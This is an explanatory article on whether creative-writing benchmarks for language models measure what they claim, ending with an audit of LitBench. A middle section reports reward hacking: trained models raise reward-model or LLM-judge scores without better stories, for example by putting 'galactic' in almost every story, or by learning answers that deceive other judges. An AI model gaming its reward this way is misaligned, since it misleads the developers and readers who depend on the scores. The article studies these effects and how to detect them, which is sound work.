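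No test significantly predicted the variety of a model's output, not even the tests that require different words. A model can learn one very diverse list and repeat it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, used "justice" in all 40 of its lists at the highest randomness setting. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, raised the average Divergent Association score of five models from 77.4 to 81.4, but it cut the number of different words that a model used across 40 lists from 296 to 97. The example benchmark's designer therefore can't use a word test in place of counting repeated ideas across stories.

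#### Why a perfect predictor can have low specificity

Arena's creative-writing scores correlate at 0.87 with MMLU-Pro. Squaring 0.87 gives 0.76, so general capability accounts for 76% of the variance in Arena scores and leaves 24%. Now imagine a test that predicts Arena scores perfectly. Its correlation with the remaining part is the square root of that part's share of the variance:

√(1 − 0.87²) = √0.243 = 0.49

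A perfect predictor of Arena can have a specificity of at most 0.49. The maximum is 0.64 for EQ-Bench, which has a correlation of 0.77 with MMLU-Pro, and 0.88 for Mazur's benchmark, which has a correlation of 0.47 with MMLU-Pro.

An imperfect test can exceed this ceiling. The general limit, for a test with validity *v* and a benchmark that correlates with capability at *R*, is

|specificity| ≤ v√(1 − R²) + |R|√(1 − v²)

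In theory, a test with a validity of only 0.49 for Arena could have a specificity of 1, if it captured everything in the Arena scores that general capability doesn't explain and nothing else. The test with the highest correlation is therefore not necessarily the best one for isolating creativity.

Subtracting general capability can also remove real skill at fiction. If a model writes better plots because it reasons better, readers benefit from that improvement. Low specificity shows that a cheaper general test would rank the models in nearly the same order, and that calling the result "creativity" needs further evidence, but it doesn't show that the benchmark's scores are wrong.

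### When benchmarks agree because of how they are scored

Researchers can also collect convergent evidence by comparing one story benchmark with others. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske warned in 1959 that two tests may agree because they use the same method, even if they measure different things. They recommended measuring several attributes by several methods, so that a researcher could see whether the attribute or the method affected the scores more.

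Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted the idea to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. None of the benchmarks covered creative writing. The researchers grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias, and dropped eight that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. Rankings from reasoning benchmarks often agreed with rankings from knowledge benchmarks as closely as with rankings from other reasoning benchmarks. The two labels therefore didn't pick out different abilities, though the rankings may have agreed because of the models' general ability, which the researchers didn't control for.

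Desai and colleagues compared pairs of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement more strongly than a shared concept. Format had twice the weight of concept (0.275 against 0.138). When they distinguished only between benchmarks with an LLM judge and all others, the weight of format rose to 0.526 and concept no longer helped predict agreement.

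This result should make designers less confident in agreement between story benchmarks that both use LLM judges, such as EQ-Bench and Mazur's. People vote on Arena, so agreement with it is better evidence that the ranking isn't an artifact of the LLM judges. But Arena scores are closely linked to general capability, so this agreement is poor evidence that a benchmark measures a specific skill.

Desai and colleagues also offer a reusable test for whether a benchmark is mislabeled. It takes the benchmark's average correlation with benchmarks for some other concept, ignoring the sign, and subtracts its average correlation with benchmarks for its own concept. A positive result suggests that the label is wrong. For the accuracy score of BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, the result was 0.15 in favor of relabeling it as reasoning. BBQ has questions that can't be answered from the given passage, so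 a model that reasons poorly can fail them without being biased.

Suppose the example benchmark's craft rating correlates at 0.85 with another story benchmark that uses an LLM judge, at 0.60 with a ranking based on human votes, and at 0.65 with tests of mathematics and programming. The relabeling result is 0.65 − 0.85 = −0.20 with the LLM-judged benchmark, and this supports the label "fiction". With the human votes it is 0.65 − 0.60 = 0.05, which slightly favors "general ability". The designer should publish the 0.85 and 0.60 correlations separately, because averaging them would hide how much of the agreement may come from the scoring method.

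### The comparison table for the example benchmark

The designer checks the scores against the earlier predictions and some new ones, and publishes every comparison, including unfavorable results. All figures below are invented. Ranges are 95% intervals, and those for single stories are probably slightly too narrow because stories by the same model resemble each other.

| Comparison | Expected | Craft rating | Originality rating |
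|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten readers, 240 stories | High | 0.52 (0.42 to 0.61) | 0.24 (0.12 to 0.36) |
| One reader with the other nine, for reference | – | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Readers' average for each of 20 models | High | 0.80 (0.55 to 0.92) | 0.45 (0.01 to 0.74) |
| The same, with general capability removed | Above zero | 0.53 (0.10 to 0.79) | 0.17 (−0.31 to 0.58) |
| Readers' ratings of the models' longer fiction | Positive | 0.70 (0.37 to 0.87) | 0.35 (−0.11 to 0.69) |
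| Story benchmark with an LLM judge | High | 0.85 (0.65 to 0.94) | 0.80 (0.55 to 0.92) |
| Ranking from human votes on creative writing | High | 0.60 (0.21 to 0.82) | 0.40 (−0.05 to 0.72) |
| Mathematics and programming | Clearly below readers | 0.65 (0.29 to 0.85) | 0.60 (0.21 to 0.82) |
| Story length, 240 stories | Near zero | 0.08 (−0.05 to 0.20) | 0.06 (−0.07 to 0.19) |
| Share of rare words, 240 stories | Same as for readers | 0.18 (readers 0.12) | 0.41 (readers 0.10) |

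The judges predict the group's opinion of a story's craft better than a typical reader does, but they are worse at predicting its opinion of originality. Their originality ratings correlate more strongly with mathematics and programming scores than with the readers' originality ratings. The readers' ratings themselves correlate with general capability at 0.50, so the specificity is (0.45 − 0.60 × 0.50)/√(1 − 0.50²), or 0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero. Rare words may be the cause, as the last row suggests. This fits the edit tests, in which rare words raise the judges' originality ratings much more than the readers'.

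As predicted, the craft rating correlates more strongly with readers' opinions (0.80) than with mathematics and programming (0.65), but with 20 models a difference of that size could easily be chance. Confirming it would take about 60 models. The designer can still say that the craft rating predicts readers' opinions beyond what general capability explains.

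## Examining what happens when the scores are used

The comparison with readers gives people some reason to act on the example benchmark's craft rating. Once the designer publishes the rating, a company may switch models, a developer may train a model on it, and a magazine may use the same judges to rate its submissions. The consequential aspect of validity covers the effects of these uses and whether any harm comes from a flaw in the scores.

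### When a bad outcome counts against the score

Under Messick's test, harm counts against validity only when it comes from construct underrepresentation or construct-irrelevant variance. Harm that follows from an accurate score is a problem of social policy.

Suppose an app company drops Model F because it ranks 17th, and F's developer then closes the team that worked on its fiction. If F ranked low because the judges undervalue plain prose, the closure results from irrelevant variance and is evidence against the ranking's validity. If readers also find F's stories dull, the closure still harms the team but is not evidence against the ranking's validity.

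Washback is the effect of a language test on teaching. Messick counted an effect as washback only if evidence linked it to the test, since teaching can be good or bad whatever the quality of the test. Teachers may drill vocabulary because it earns marks on an exam, or because they always have. Similarly, if F's developer had decided to close the team before the ranking appeared, the ranking would not have caused the closure, however biased it was. The case against a score therefore needs evidence that the score is flawed, that harm occurred, and that the flaw led to the harm through how people used the score.

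Messick applied the same reasoning to benefits, which he treated as predictions in the construct's nomological network. If people who choose a model by its rank don't get better stories, either the score means something other than the designer thought or people aren't using it as planned. He also suggested weighing a proposed use against its alternatives. Someone who needs one birthday story could send the request to three cheap models and keep the story they like best, which might work better than using a leaderboard.

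### Do consequences belong to validity?

James Popham and William Mehrens argued in 1997 that testers should study consequences but shouldn't treat them as part of validity. Mehrens gave the example of a man with a high reading on a PSA test for prostate cancer. Whether the reading accurately indicates cancer is a separate question from what happens to him after treatment.

Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, develops this into separate questions about what the scores mean and whether anyone should use them for a given purpose. Even if a biology exam matched the curriculum perfectly, schools would still need to justify withholding diplomas from students who fail it. The exam could also lead more students to stay in school without measuring their knowledge of biology. Cizek adds that nobody has produced the single "integrated evaluative judgment" in Messick's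 definition. He wants testers to justify each use separately, with evidence on consequences, costs, alternatives and fairness.

Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, replies that testers have taught courts and the public to understand "valid" as adequate for a purpose, so a narrower definition would now mislead them. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that selected workers with intelligence tests. The tests might have measured intelligence well, but the company had no evidence that they were related to the job. Shepard also thinks that a tester can't settle the meaning of a score before considering its use, because the use determines which evidence about meaning is relevant. An IQ test could be valid enough for research on fetal alcohol syndrome but not for placing a child in special education. Shepard says that Cizek looks for the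 missing integrated judgments in single publications, when they come from programs of research.

Robert Linn and Suzanne Lane also include consequences in validation. In *Validity evidence based on testing consequences*, Lane (2014) argues that when a testing program promises an outcome, the validity argument should include evidence about that outcome. Linn included consequences partly because he thought testers would be more likely to look for side effects if the profession treated them as central to validation. Lane also reports a more demanding view from Cronbach, who suggested in 1988 that bad consequences could invalidate a use of a test even when the test had no design flaw. On that view, the closure of F's team might count against the ranking even if F's stories are dull.

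For a benchmark designer, much of this dispute is about terminology. If Model F lost customers because the judges were biased, both sides would want the designer to fix the scoring. Cizek accepts that the results of using a test occasionally reveal a badly defined construct, and cites Guion's example of workers who packed golf balls from an assembly line. The line was so close to the workers that men, whose arms are longer on average, were too cramped to work fast, so arm length affected a score for packing speed. Both sides also separate the price of running the judges from the claim about what the scores mean, since Shepard excludes cost from validity and Cizek counts it under justification.

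The difference matters in practice when nobody has studied a use yet. Cizek's approach lets the designer call the craft rating a valid measure of skill at short fiction and leave the question of training for later. Shepard's approach requires the designer to name the use before calling the rating valid. This is safer for a public leaderboard, because many visitors would read "validated" as approval for whatever use they had in mind. Cizek's separation also has an advantage, since it keeps people from mistaking a good correlation with readers for evidence that the ranking helps them. The designer of the example benchmark combines the two approaches by naming a use beside every claim of validity and reporting benefits separately from correlations.

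### Training a model on the score

The interpretation and use statement requires separate evidence before anyone uses the scores as a training reward. Developers already train models on scores of this kind. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) used an LLM judge that gave each text a 0 or a 1. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), a Gemini model chose the better of two stories. The model's prompt included a warning against preferring a story merely for being shorter, but none against preferring one for being longer.

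In a common form of this training, a model writes several stories for the same prompt, and the developer adjusts it to write more like the ones that scored above the group's average. A rise in the training score is poor evidence that the stories improved, because the procedure is designed to raise it. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) calls the rise "guaranteed" and uninformative by itself. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score in ways that don't improve the work.

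In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) produced reward hacking in fiction under controlled conditions. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on prompts from LitBench, using one of LitBench's reward models to score its stories. At each of 200 steps, the model wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts. The researchers tested saved copies of the model on EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3, which was not used in training.

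A second run added penalties. Every five steps, another language model read 32 recent stories, looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favor, and could write a penalty for one. A judge then checked every new story for the listed habits:

training reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalized habits in the story

| Training run | Reward model's score, late in training | EQ-Bench, best copy | EQ-Bench, final copy |
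|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 12.19 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With penalties | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

In the first run, the reward model's score kept rising while the EQ-Bench score fell. That run ended 1.26 points above the second on the reward model's scale, but the second run scored higher on EQ-Bench. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a 1.26-point gap between two stories corresponds to a prediction that Reddit users would prefer the higher-scoring story about 78% of the time. By the end of the first run, almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt.

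Fein and colleagues had good evidence for LitBench's reward models. The reward models predicted upvotes well and, in an online study, agreed with people's preferences among new machine-written stories. But no one had trained the models that wrote those stories to score highly. Training a model to do so exposed both of Messick's threats. The reward model gave higher scores for something associated with galactic stories, which is irrelevant variance. It also scored each story alone, so it couldn't penalize a model for writing about the same subject every time. This is underrepresentation if the developer wants a model that can write many kinds of story.

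Long training alone might have made the model worse, but the second run lasted just as long and kept most of its gains. A more serious rival explanation is that the model in the second run may partly have learned to avoid writing that language models score poorly, because language models wrote and applied the penalties and EQ-Bench's scorer is also a language model. The experiment shows that the two automated scores diverged, but only judgments from human readers could show which was right.

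Another automated judge can't settle whether higher scores reflect better writing. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that a small model trained on an LLM judge's scores learned to produce answers that also deceived other judges. The model won around 90% of its comparisons on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark.

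A more accurate judge helps with only part of the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of medical and scientific answers, separates errors in applying a rubric from gaps in the rubric itself. Strong LLM judges that didn't use the rubric rated the overall quality of the medical answers on a seven-point scale. Their ratings fell by 2.26 points after training with a weaker judge and by 0.95 after training with a stronger one. The stronger training judge made fewer errors in applying the rubric but still ignored everything the rubric left out. Similarly, a better judge for the example benchmark could stop rewarding ornate prose and still ignore repetition.

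Training on an automated score can also produce stories that a reader prefers. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), one reader compared stories written for 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote each, and preferred the reward-trained model's story in 72% of comparisons. The 95% interval is 58% to 83%, which doesn't account for differences between readers.

#### Repairing the reward

Correcting a scorer's known biases before training a model on it may not prevent the model from exploiting others. Baldo and colleagues tried this with a reward model for counseling replies. They added about 15,000 pairs that showed the habits an earlier model had exploited and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on a test set barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. A counseling model then trained on it exploited mostly different habits, and its score on an outside benchmark again rose and then fell.

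A defense can also remove good work. *Comedic Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper on training models to be funny in conversation, found that a fluency score detected shuffled text, but a later combined reward also screened out some witty replies. Similarly, a penalty for rare words in fiction might stop a model from writing nonsense about an eschaton pooling in existential void, but it might also prevent stories that need technical terms, such as one narrated by a chemist.

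*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at every training step, which changes the reward so that a model can't rely on one template. Because reward hacking sets in late, it also tracks quality throughout training with a measure that isn't used in training. A developer who kept only the last version of the model might never learn that an earlier one was better.

#### Did OpenAI train GPT-5 to please other models?

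Christoph Heilig found that GPT models rated his far-fetched texts above plain prose. In 2025 he suggested that OpenAI had tuned GPT-5's writing so that other models would rate it highly. The experiments on reward hacking make this plausible, but they don't show what OpenAI did. GPT-5 could instead have learned strange metaphors from published poetry, or from human raters who liked them on first reading.

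*Is the Judge Its Twin?* found that general post-training changed how models wrote much more than it changed their preferences as judges. A change in style after training is therefore weak evidence that anyone trained the model to suit a judge, since general post-training could also explain it.

OpenAI could test the hypothesis by training two copies of the same early model, one with an LLM judge's scores in the reward and one without. If Heilig is right, LLM judges' ratings should rise further above readers' ratings for the first copy's stories. Outsiders could compare stories from GPT-5 and its predecessor in the same way. A wider gap between judges' and readers' ratings for GPT-5 would fit the hypothesis, but other changes between the two models could also have caused it.

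#### A training test for the example benchmark

Before approving the craft rating as a reward, the designer asks a developer to train Model B on it and save copies of the model during training. For each saved copy, readers compare 300 pairs of stories, one from that copy and one from the original model, without knowing which is which. The results are hypothetical.

| Training step | Judges' craft rating | Readers who prefer the trained copy (95% interval) |
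|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.3 | – |
| 50 | 7.8 | 58% (52% to 63%) |
| 100 | 8.2 | 55% (49% to 61%) |
| 200 | 8.7 | 41% (36% to 47%) |

The judges' rating rises throughout training, but by step 200 readers prefer the original model. These results support training on the craft rating for about 50 steps, but only if readers monitor the stories.

To find out whether ornate prose caused the decline, the developer repeats the training with judges that see every story rewritten in plain style. If readers' preferences no longer decline, the bias toward ornate prose was probably responsible. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead adds known biases to a scorer to see how they lead to reward hacking. The designer could likewise give a bonus to any story that mentions rain. If rain becomes common in the stories within 50 training steps,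 a natural bias of the same size could do as much damage.

### Choosing a model to help people write

A company might use the ranking to choose a model for an app that suggests ideas to human writers. The interpretation and use statement covers models that write whole stories, so this is a new use. One foreseeable harm is that people who get ideas from the same model will write similar stories.

Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser tested how AI ideas affect story writing in an experiment published in *Science Advances* in 2024. About 300 people wrote eight-sentence stories. Some wrote alone, some could get one idea from GPT-4, and others could get up to five. Readers rated the stories by writers with access to AI ideas as more creative on average, and the gain was largest for writers who had scored low on the Divergent Association Task. But the stories by writers with AI access were more similar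 to each other than the ones people wrote alone. Asking an app's customers whether they liked their own stories would not reveal this loss of variety.

The experiment is good evidence that help from a model can make people's stories more alike. It can't show that choosing a model by its rank adds to the problem, because everyone who got help used the same model. The ranking would add to the problem only if the company chose a repetitive model because the score ignores repetition, writers adopted that model's ideas, and their stories became more alike than they would have with another model. A rival explanation is that any widely used model would have the same effect, which is plausible because Jiang and colleagues found that different models give similar answers to the same request.

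The company can test the two explanations by randomly assigning 300 writers to work alone, with top-ranked Model A, or with lower-ranked Model K, whose ideas vary more. Suppose the average similarity between stories from the same prompt is 0.62 for people working alone, 0.70 with Model A and 0.69 with Model K. Then nearly all the increase comes from using a model at all, and a better ranking wouldn't have prevented it. If the figure for Model K were 0.63, most of the increase would come from choosing Model A over Model K. By Messick's test, that would be evidence against using the ranking to choose a writing assistant, because a score for that purpose should cover the variety of a model's ideas. The claim about skill in a single attempt would be unaffected.

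How much harm sameness does depends on whether the writers share readers. Two families who never meet lose nothing if their bedtime stories have the same dragon, but it is a problem for an editor if 60 of 500 submissions are about that dragon.

### Scoring human writers with the same judges

The interpretation and use statement also rules out comparisons with human writers. An editor with 2,000 contest entries might still have the two judges rate them and then read only the top tenth. Anyone who uses the scorer this way has to supply the missing evidence for that use, and research findings so far are discouraging.

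*StoryAlign* concluded that current reward models often favor machine-written stories over human ones. The Llama judge in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* did the same when given only the texts. In a contest, such a judge could favor a writer who had a model polish the entry over one who didn't, even if readers saw no improvement. Automated judges can also be less accurate for some writers, as GPT-4o was for native speakers of Persian.

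Essay scoring provides more direct evidence of unequal treatment. In 2012, the ETS researchers Brent Bridgeman, Catherine Trapani and Yigal Attali compared e-rater's scores with human readers' scores on two large exams. The scores were similar for most groups, but e-rater scored test-takers from mainland China higher than human readers did, and African American test-takers somewhat lower. A high overall correlation with human scores can therefore hide errors that consistently favor one group over another.

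In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models texts in African American English and in standard American English and asked about the people who had written them. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. The experiment didn't involve rating stories, but it shows that models respond to dialect in harmful ways, so a designer has good reason to check for the same response in a scorer.

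A gap between two groups' average ratings doesn't prove bias, because the groups may differ in practice, schooling or the time they had to write. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which Lane quotes, tell testers to investigate whether an unintended effect comes from a flaw in the test.

The editor can use paired stories to separate bias from real differences. Writers fluent in both dialects write each story twice, once in African American English and once in standard English, and readers who know both dialects check that neither version is better written. Suppose the judges rate the African American English versions 0.6 of a standard deviation lower. If ratings are normally distributed and the cutoff passes the top tenth, a writer whose stories have a 10% chance of reaching the editor in standard English would have a 3% chance with the same stories in African American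 English. That loss would come from irrelevant variance and would count against using the scores to choose what the editor reads.

The readers' check matters because dialect can be part of a story's craft. If a narrator's voice depends on the rhythms of African American English, the version in standard English may be weaker. Equal scores from the judge would then be a case of construct underrepresentation, because they would miss something that readers valued.

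### A monitoring plan for the example benchmark

The designer writes the monitoring plan before publishing any scores. It covers the approved use and the three likeliest extensions.

| Use | Expected benefit | Foreseeable harm | What the designer measures | Other causes to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public ranking | People get better stories | Plain-styled models lose customers | Readers' ratings of stories from models that people chose with and without the ranking | Price, brand and advertising |
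| Training reward | Trained models write better | Ornate or repetitive stories | Readers' preferences between saved copies, and repeated central ideas | New training data or other rewards |
| Choosing a writing assistant | Each writer's stories improve | Different people's stories become alike | Similarity between stories by different users | Using any shared model |
| Scoring human writers | Editors save time | Some groups lose places unfairly | Ratings of paired versions of the same story | Real differences in quality |

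To test whether the ranking benefits visitors, the designer randomly assigns 400 of them to see either the ranking and the models' prices or only the prices. Each visitor chooses a model and submits a prompt. Readers then rate the resulting stories without knowing which group they came from. If the ratings of individual stories have a standard deviation of 1.2, the experiment can detect a difference of about 0.24 points. A smaller benefit might exist, but the designer couldn't claim it from this experiment.

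#### The readers' panel

Every three months, ten regular readers of short fiction rate 240 new stories written from private prompts, as in the original comparison. Nobody uses their ratings to train a model or adjust a judge, and developers never see the stories. Shepard explains why an outside measure is necessary. In American schools, practicing the format of a high-stakes test raised scores on it, so showing that students had learned more required a measure that such practice couldn't inflate. Similarly, a model that has learned the two judges' preferences may score higher without writing better stories.

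The panel also checks sudden improvements. If the judges rate a new version of a model at least 0.6 points above the old one, the panel compares 300 pairs of stories from the two versions. If readers in general prefer the new version 60% of the time, this check will detect their preference more than 90% of the time. If the panel shows no clear preference, the designer publishes that result beside the model's score and removes the new version from the ranking until a second check.

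#### When to retire a score

Center for Assessment's *Advancing Contemporary Validity Theory and Practice* observes that when evidence goes against a testing program already in operation, testers and users look for repairs and rarely start over. A popular leaderboard would face similar pressure, since developers will have advertised their positions on it. The designer therefore commits in advance to a rule for responding to unfavorable evidence.

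The rule compares how well the judges and a single reader predict the group's opinion of a story. In the first round, the judges predicted the group's opinion of craft better than the reader did, with a correlation of 0.52 compared with 0.37. If the judges' correlation falls below the single reader's in two rounds in a row, the designer retires the rating.

The designer recalculates the single reader's figure every time because the correlations could fall even if the judges haven't become worse. If all the models improve until their stories are about equally good, readers will also agree less with each other, and a designer using a fixed cutoff would wrongly blame the judges for the drop. Requiring two rounds reduces the risk of retiring a sound rating because of one unlucky sample.

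The originality rating has already failed once, with 0.24 for the judges and 0.30 for a single reader, though a gap that small could be due to chance. The designer keeps the rating out of the public ranking until the next round and retires it if it fails again. A replacement judge gets a new version number and goes through the edit tests and the readers' comparison from the beginning. Evidence collected for the old judge doesn't count toward the new one.

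## Deciding which evidence to collect, with one benchmark audited

The designer of the example benchmark could keep running studies for years, but Messick allowed gaps in the evidence if the designer could justify them. For example, a designer who can't search a model's training data for copied stories can test the model on private prompts or make a narrower claim.

### Setting priorities

Kane and two colleagues, whom Lane quotes, advise giving the most attention to the weakest part of an argument, because the whole argument is no stronger than that part. Suppose the designer is 90% confident in each of the generalization, extrapolation and decision steps but only 40% confident in the scoring step. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole argument holds is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4, or 29%. Becoming certain about generalization would raise that chance only to 32%, while raising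 confidence in scoring to 80% would double it to 58%.

This rule identifies which step needs evidence, but not which study to run. For choosing a study, Messick recommended four criteria from Cronbach: how uncertain people are beforehand, how much they could learn from the study, what it costs, and how far it could settle disagreement. The designer might compare three studies as follows.

| Study | Prior uncertainty | Information yield | Cost | Power to settle disagreement |
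|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two LLM judges | Low | Raises the generalizability coefficient from 0.87 to 0.92 | 9,600 more ratings, no readers | Low, since critics suspect that all judges share a bias |
| Edit stories and see whether ratings change | High | Could rule out either rating | About 65 reader hours | Medium, since critics can dispute the edits |
| Have ten readers rate 240 stories | High | Could rule out either rating | 120 reader hours | High, since the claim refers to readers' opinions |

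Adding judges does the least to support the weak step, although it requires no readers. The designer should run the edit tests before collecting readers' ratings, because a judge that fails the tests needs to be fixed before anyone spends 120 hours on a comparison. The designer could also drop "original" from the claim, which would remove the weakest step without requiring new evidence.

Neither method catches an assumption the designer forgot to write down, so the designer still has to check the argument against the six aspects.

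### What benchmark designers do now

*Measuring what Matters* is the best survey of current practice. It searched 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and natural language processing. A keyword filter, a screening by GPT-4o mini and a manual check reduced these to 445 papers that introduced a benchmark. Then 29 experts answered 21 questions about each paper.

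The reviewers found that 78.2% of the papers defined the attribute they measured, but judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. In 61.2% of the papers, the attribute combined several abilities, as skill at short fiction does.

Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling of tasks, and 12.3% used convenience sampling alone. The paper gives 27.0% in one passage as the share that combined convenience sampling with other methods, and in another as the share that used it at all, so the total using convenience sampling is either 27% or 39%.

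Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Readers of the other 84% can't tell whether one model's lead over another is due to chance.

About half of the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity. This percentage makes the field look better than it is, because the reviewers counted arguments as modest as a claim that the tasks resemble real work. When two reviewers coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so small differences between these percentages mean little. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies and hobbyists publish without peer review, including some of the best-known creative-writing leaderboards.

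The sample also ends in 2024. In March 2026, Timo Freiesleben wrote in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that researchers had "largely ignored" the standards for human tests and were only gradually becoming aware of them. This is one philosopher's assessment, but it doesn't suggest that practice has changed rapidly since then.

*Measuring what Matters* makes eight recommendations, each with a checklist:

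1. Define the attribute.
2. Measure that attribute and nothing else.
3. Build a representative set of tasks.
4. Acknowledge the limits of reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination.
6. Compare models with statistics.
7. Analyze the errors that models make.
8. Justify the benchmark's construct validity.

The checklist doesn't rank these items, and its authors don't expect every benchmark to satisfy all of them. They ask designers to publish the completed list with a reason for each gap, much as Messick did. When they audited GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they found that it lacked an error analysis and was probably contaminated, but they still concluded that it is generally valid for school mathematics. They were more cautious about treating its scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

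### How Fein and colleagues built LitBench

LitBench (2025) is a good subject for an audit because its creators published unusually full evidence and other researchers have used it for several purposes. It produces two kinds of score. One is a judge's accuracy, the share of story pairs in which the judge picks the story with more upvotes. The other is the number a LitBench reward model gives to a single story.

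Fein and colleagues kept stories from r/WritingPrompts that had at least 10 upvotes, at least 50 words and no more than 2,048 tokens. They paired stories written for the same prompt if the one with more upvotes led by at least 25% of its own total. That story also had to be the later of the two, because an earlier story has more time to collect votes. They then balanced the pairs for length. The training stories date from before 2023 and the test stories from 2023 or later.

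To check the cleaning, they trained small reward models on less filtered data. Accuracy leveled off at about 65% without the rule about posting times and at 70% without the length balancing. Both were below the result for the cleaned data, which had less than an eighth as many pairs. This is good evidence that the filters matter, but the test pairs had passed through the same filters, which gave the cleaned training data an advantage.

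| Scorer | Accuracy on 2,480 test pairs |
|---|---|
| Best reward models | 78% |
| Reward model that writes out its reasoning first | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without training | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek R1, without training | 71.0% |
| GPT-4.1, without training | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without training | 58.1% |

The untrained judges saw each pair in both orders. Fein and colleagues wrote several prompts for them and chose the most accurate one for each family of models. Some of the candidate prompts asked which story was better written and others asked which would get more upvotes, so two judges in the table may have answered different questions.

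#### The human check

Fein and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. The reward model picked the best and worst story for each prompt, and 10 to 13 of 46 crowdworkers compared each pair. They preferred the story the model had picked as best 56.4% of the time. One pair per prompt gives 400 to 520 votes, so the 95% interval is at least as wide as 52% to 61%.

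The 56.4% agreement is probably better than chance, but the test was easy because it compared the best and worst of 64 stories. If the reward model's scores follow a normal curve, those two stories would differ by about 4.7 standard deviations on average, compared with about 1.1 for two random stories. If readers' preferences also depend on the scores as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, agreement on two random stories would be only about 52%. Some of the disagreement with the reward model must come from crowdworkers disagreeing with each other, so a fair assessment would need to compare the 56.4% with how often one crowdworker agreed with the rest.

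In an earlier version of the paper, Fein and colleagues gave the split as 57% to 41% and reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these pairs. That comparison favored the reward model, because the pairs were chosen from those it rated far apart. Claude might have done better on pairs that it rated far apart itself.

### What do upvotes on a writing forum measure?

A story gets an upvote when somebody sees it, reads at least part of it, likes something about it and bothers to click, and the story's quality affects only some of these steps.

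Earlier votes affect later ones. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) reports an experiment in which a single random upvote raised a Reddit post's later score on average, and a single random downvote lowered it. It also estimates that only 0.25% of daily visitors vote. Stories on r/WritingPrompts are comments, not posts, so the effect there may be larger or smaller. Measuring it is feasible, since *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) reports an experiment with random votes on 128,316 Reddit comments.

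Chance can also decide which story wins. The narrowest win that LitBench allows is 14 votes to 10. If 24 votes were split at random between two equally appealing stories, one of them would lead by at least four votes 54% of the time. Many pairs have wider gaps, but LitBench counts a win of 14 to 10 the same as one of 500 to 10.

Random label errors do limited harm to a comparison of judges. If 10% of the labels were reversed at random, a judge that matched the forum's real preference 85% of the time would score 78%, and one that matched it 79% of the time would score 73%. The gap would shrink, but the order would stay the same. The forum's taste is a bigger problem because it gives some judges an advantage over others. The earlier version of the paper cites reports that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

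Fein and colleagues trained a simple model on 32 interpretable features of the stories to find out which features predict the labels. It predicted the label correctly for 61.2% of held-out pairs. Detailed inner thoughts, jokes about storytelling itself and witty dialogue made a story more likely to win. Sustained first-person narration made a story less likely to win and had the largest effect of any listed feature. Long passages of world-building, which the judge in *LLM Review* was told to reward, also made a story less likely to win. An excellent first-person story about an invented world could therefore score well with that judge but lose according to these labels.

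Fein and colleagues take the literary character of these features as a sign that the labels reflect writing quality and not just popularity. This argument is weaker than it looks because the analysis used only the stories' text, so it could not have shown that a story won due to its author's fame or the hour it was posted. The text can also reveal which story won, since Reddit authors sometimes add a note thanking readers for their votes, and none of the cleaning steps in the paper removes such notes.

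### LitBench under the six aspects

| Aspect | Evidence present | Evidence missing | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Thousands of complete stories by people, on varied prompts | Unpopular stories, other forums, machine-written stories | A good judge has learned what one forum likes |
| Substantive | Features that predict wins, and a reading of 50 pairs | Edits that damage a story without changing its style | Judges use clues to popularity, such as thank-you notes |
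| Structural | Balanced lengths, both orders shown to untrained judges | Evidence that one scale of quality fits all readers | The score averages incompatible tastes |
| Generalizability | Test stories newer than the training stories | A second set of votes on the same stories | Narrow wins reflect chance or early votes |
| External | Crowdworkers' choices and five outside test sets | Experienced readers, and a control for general capability | The reward model predicts votes but not quality |
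| Consequential | A warning about noisy votes | A training trial, which others have since run | Any reward model would fail under long training |

The five outside test sets, which mostly contain edited, machine-written drafts, are the most informative item in the table. The best LitBench reward model was right 66.8% of the time on one set, but between 47% and 54% on the other four, where guessing gives 50%. Fein and colleagues reply that these sets differ substantially from LitBench, which covers whole stories by people. That is a good defense of using the model to judge human stories, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to train a language model, because every story in training will be machine-written.

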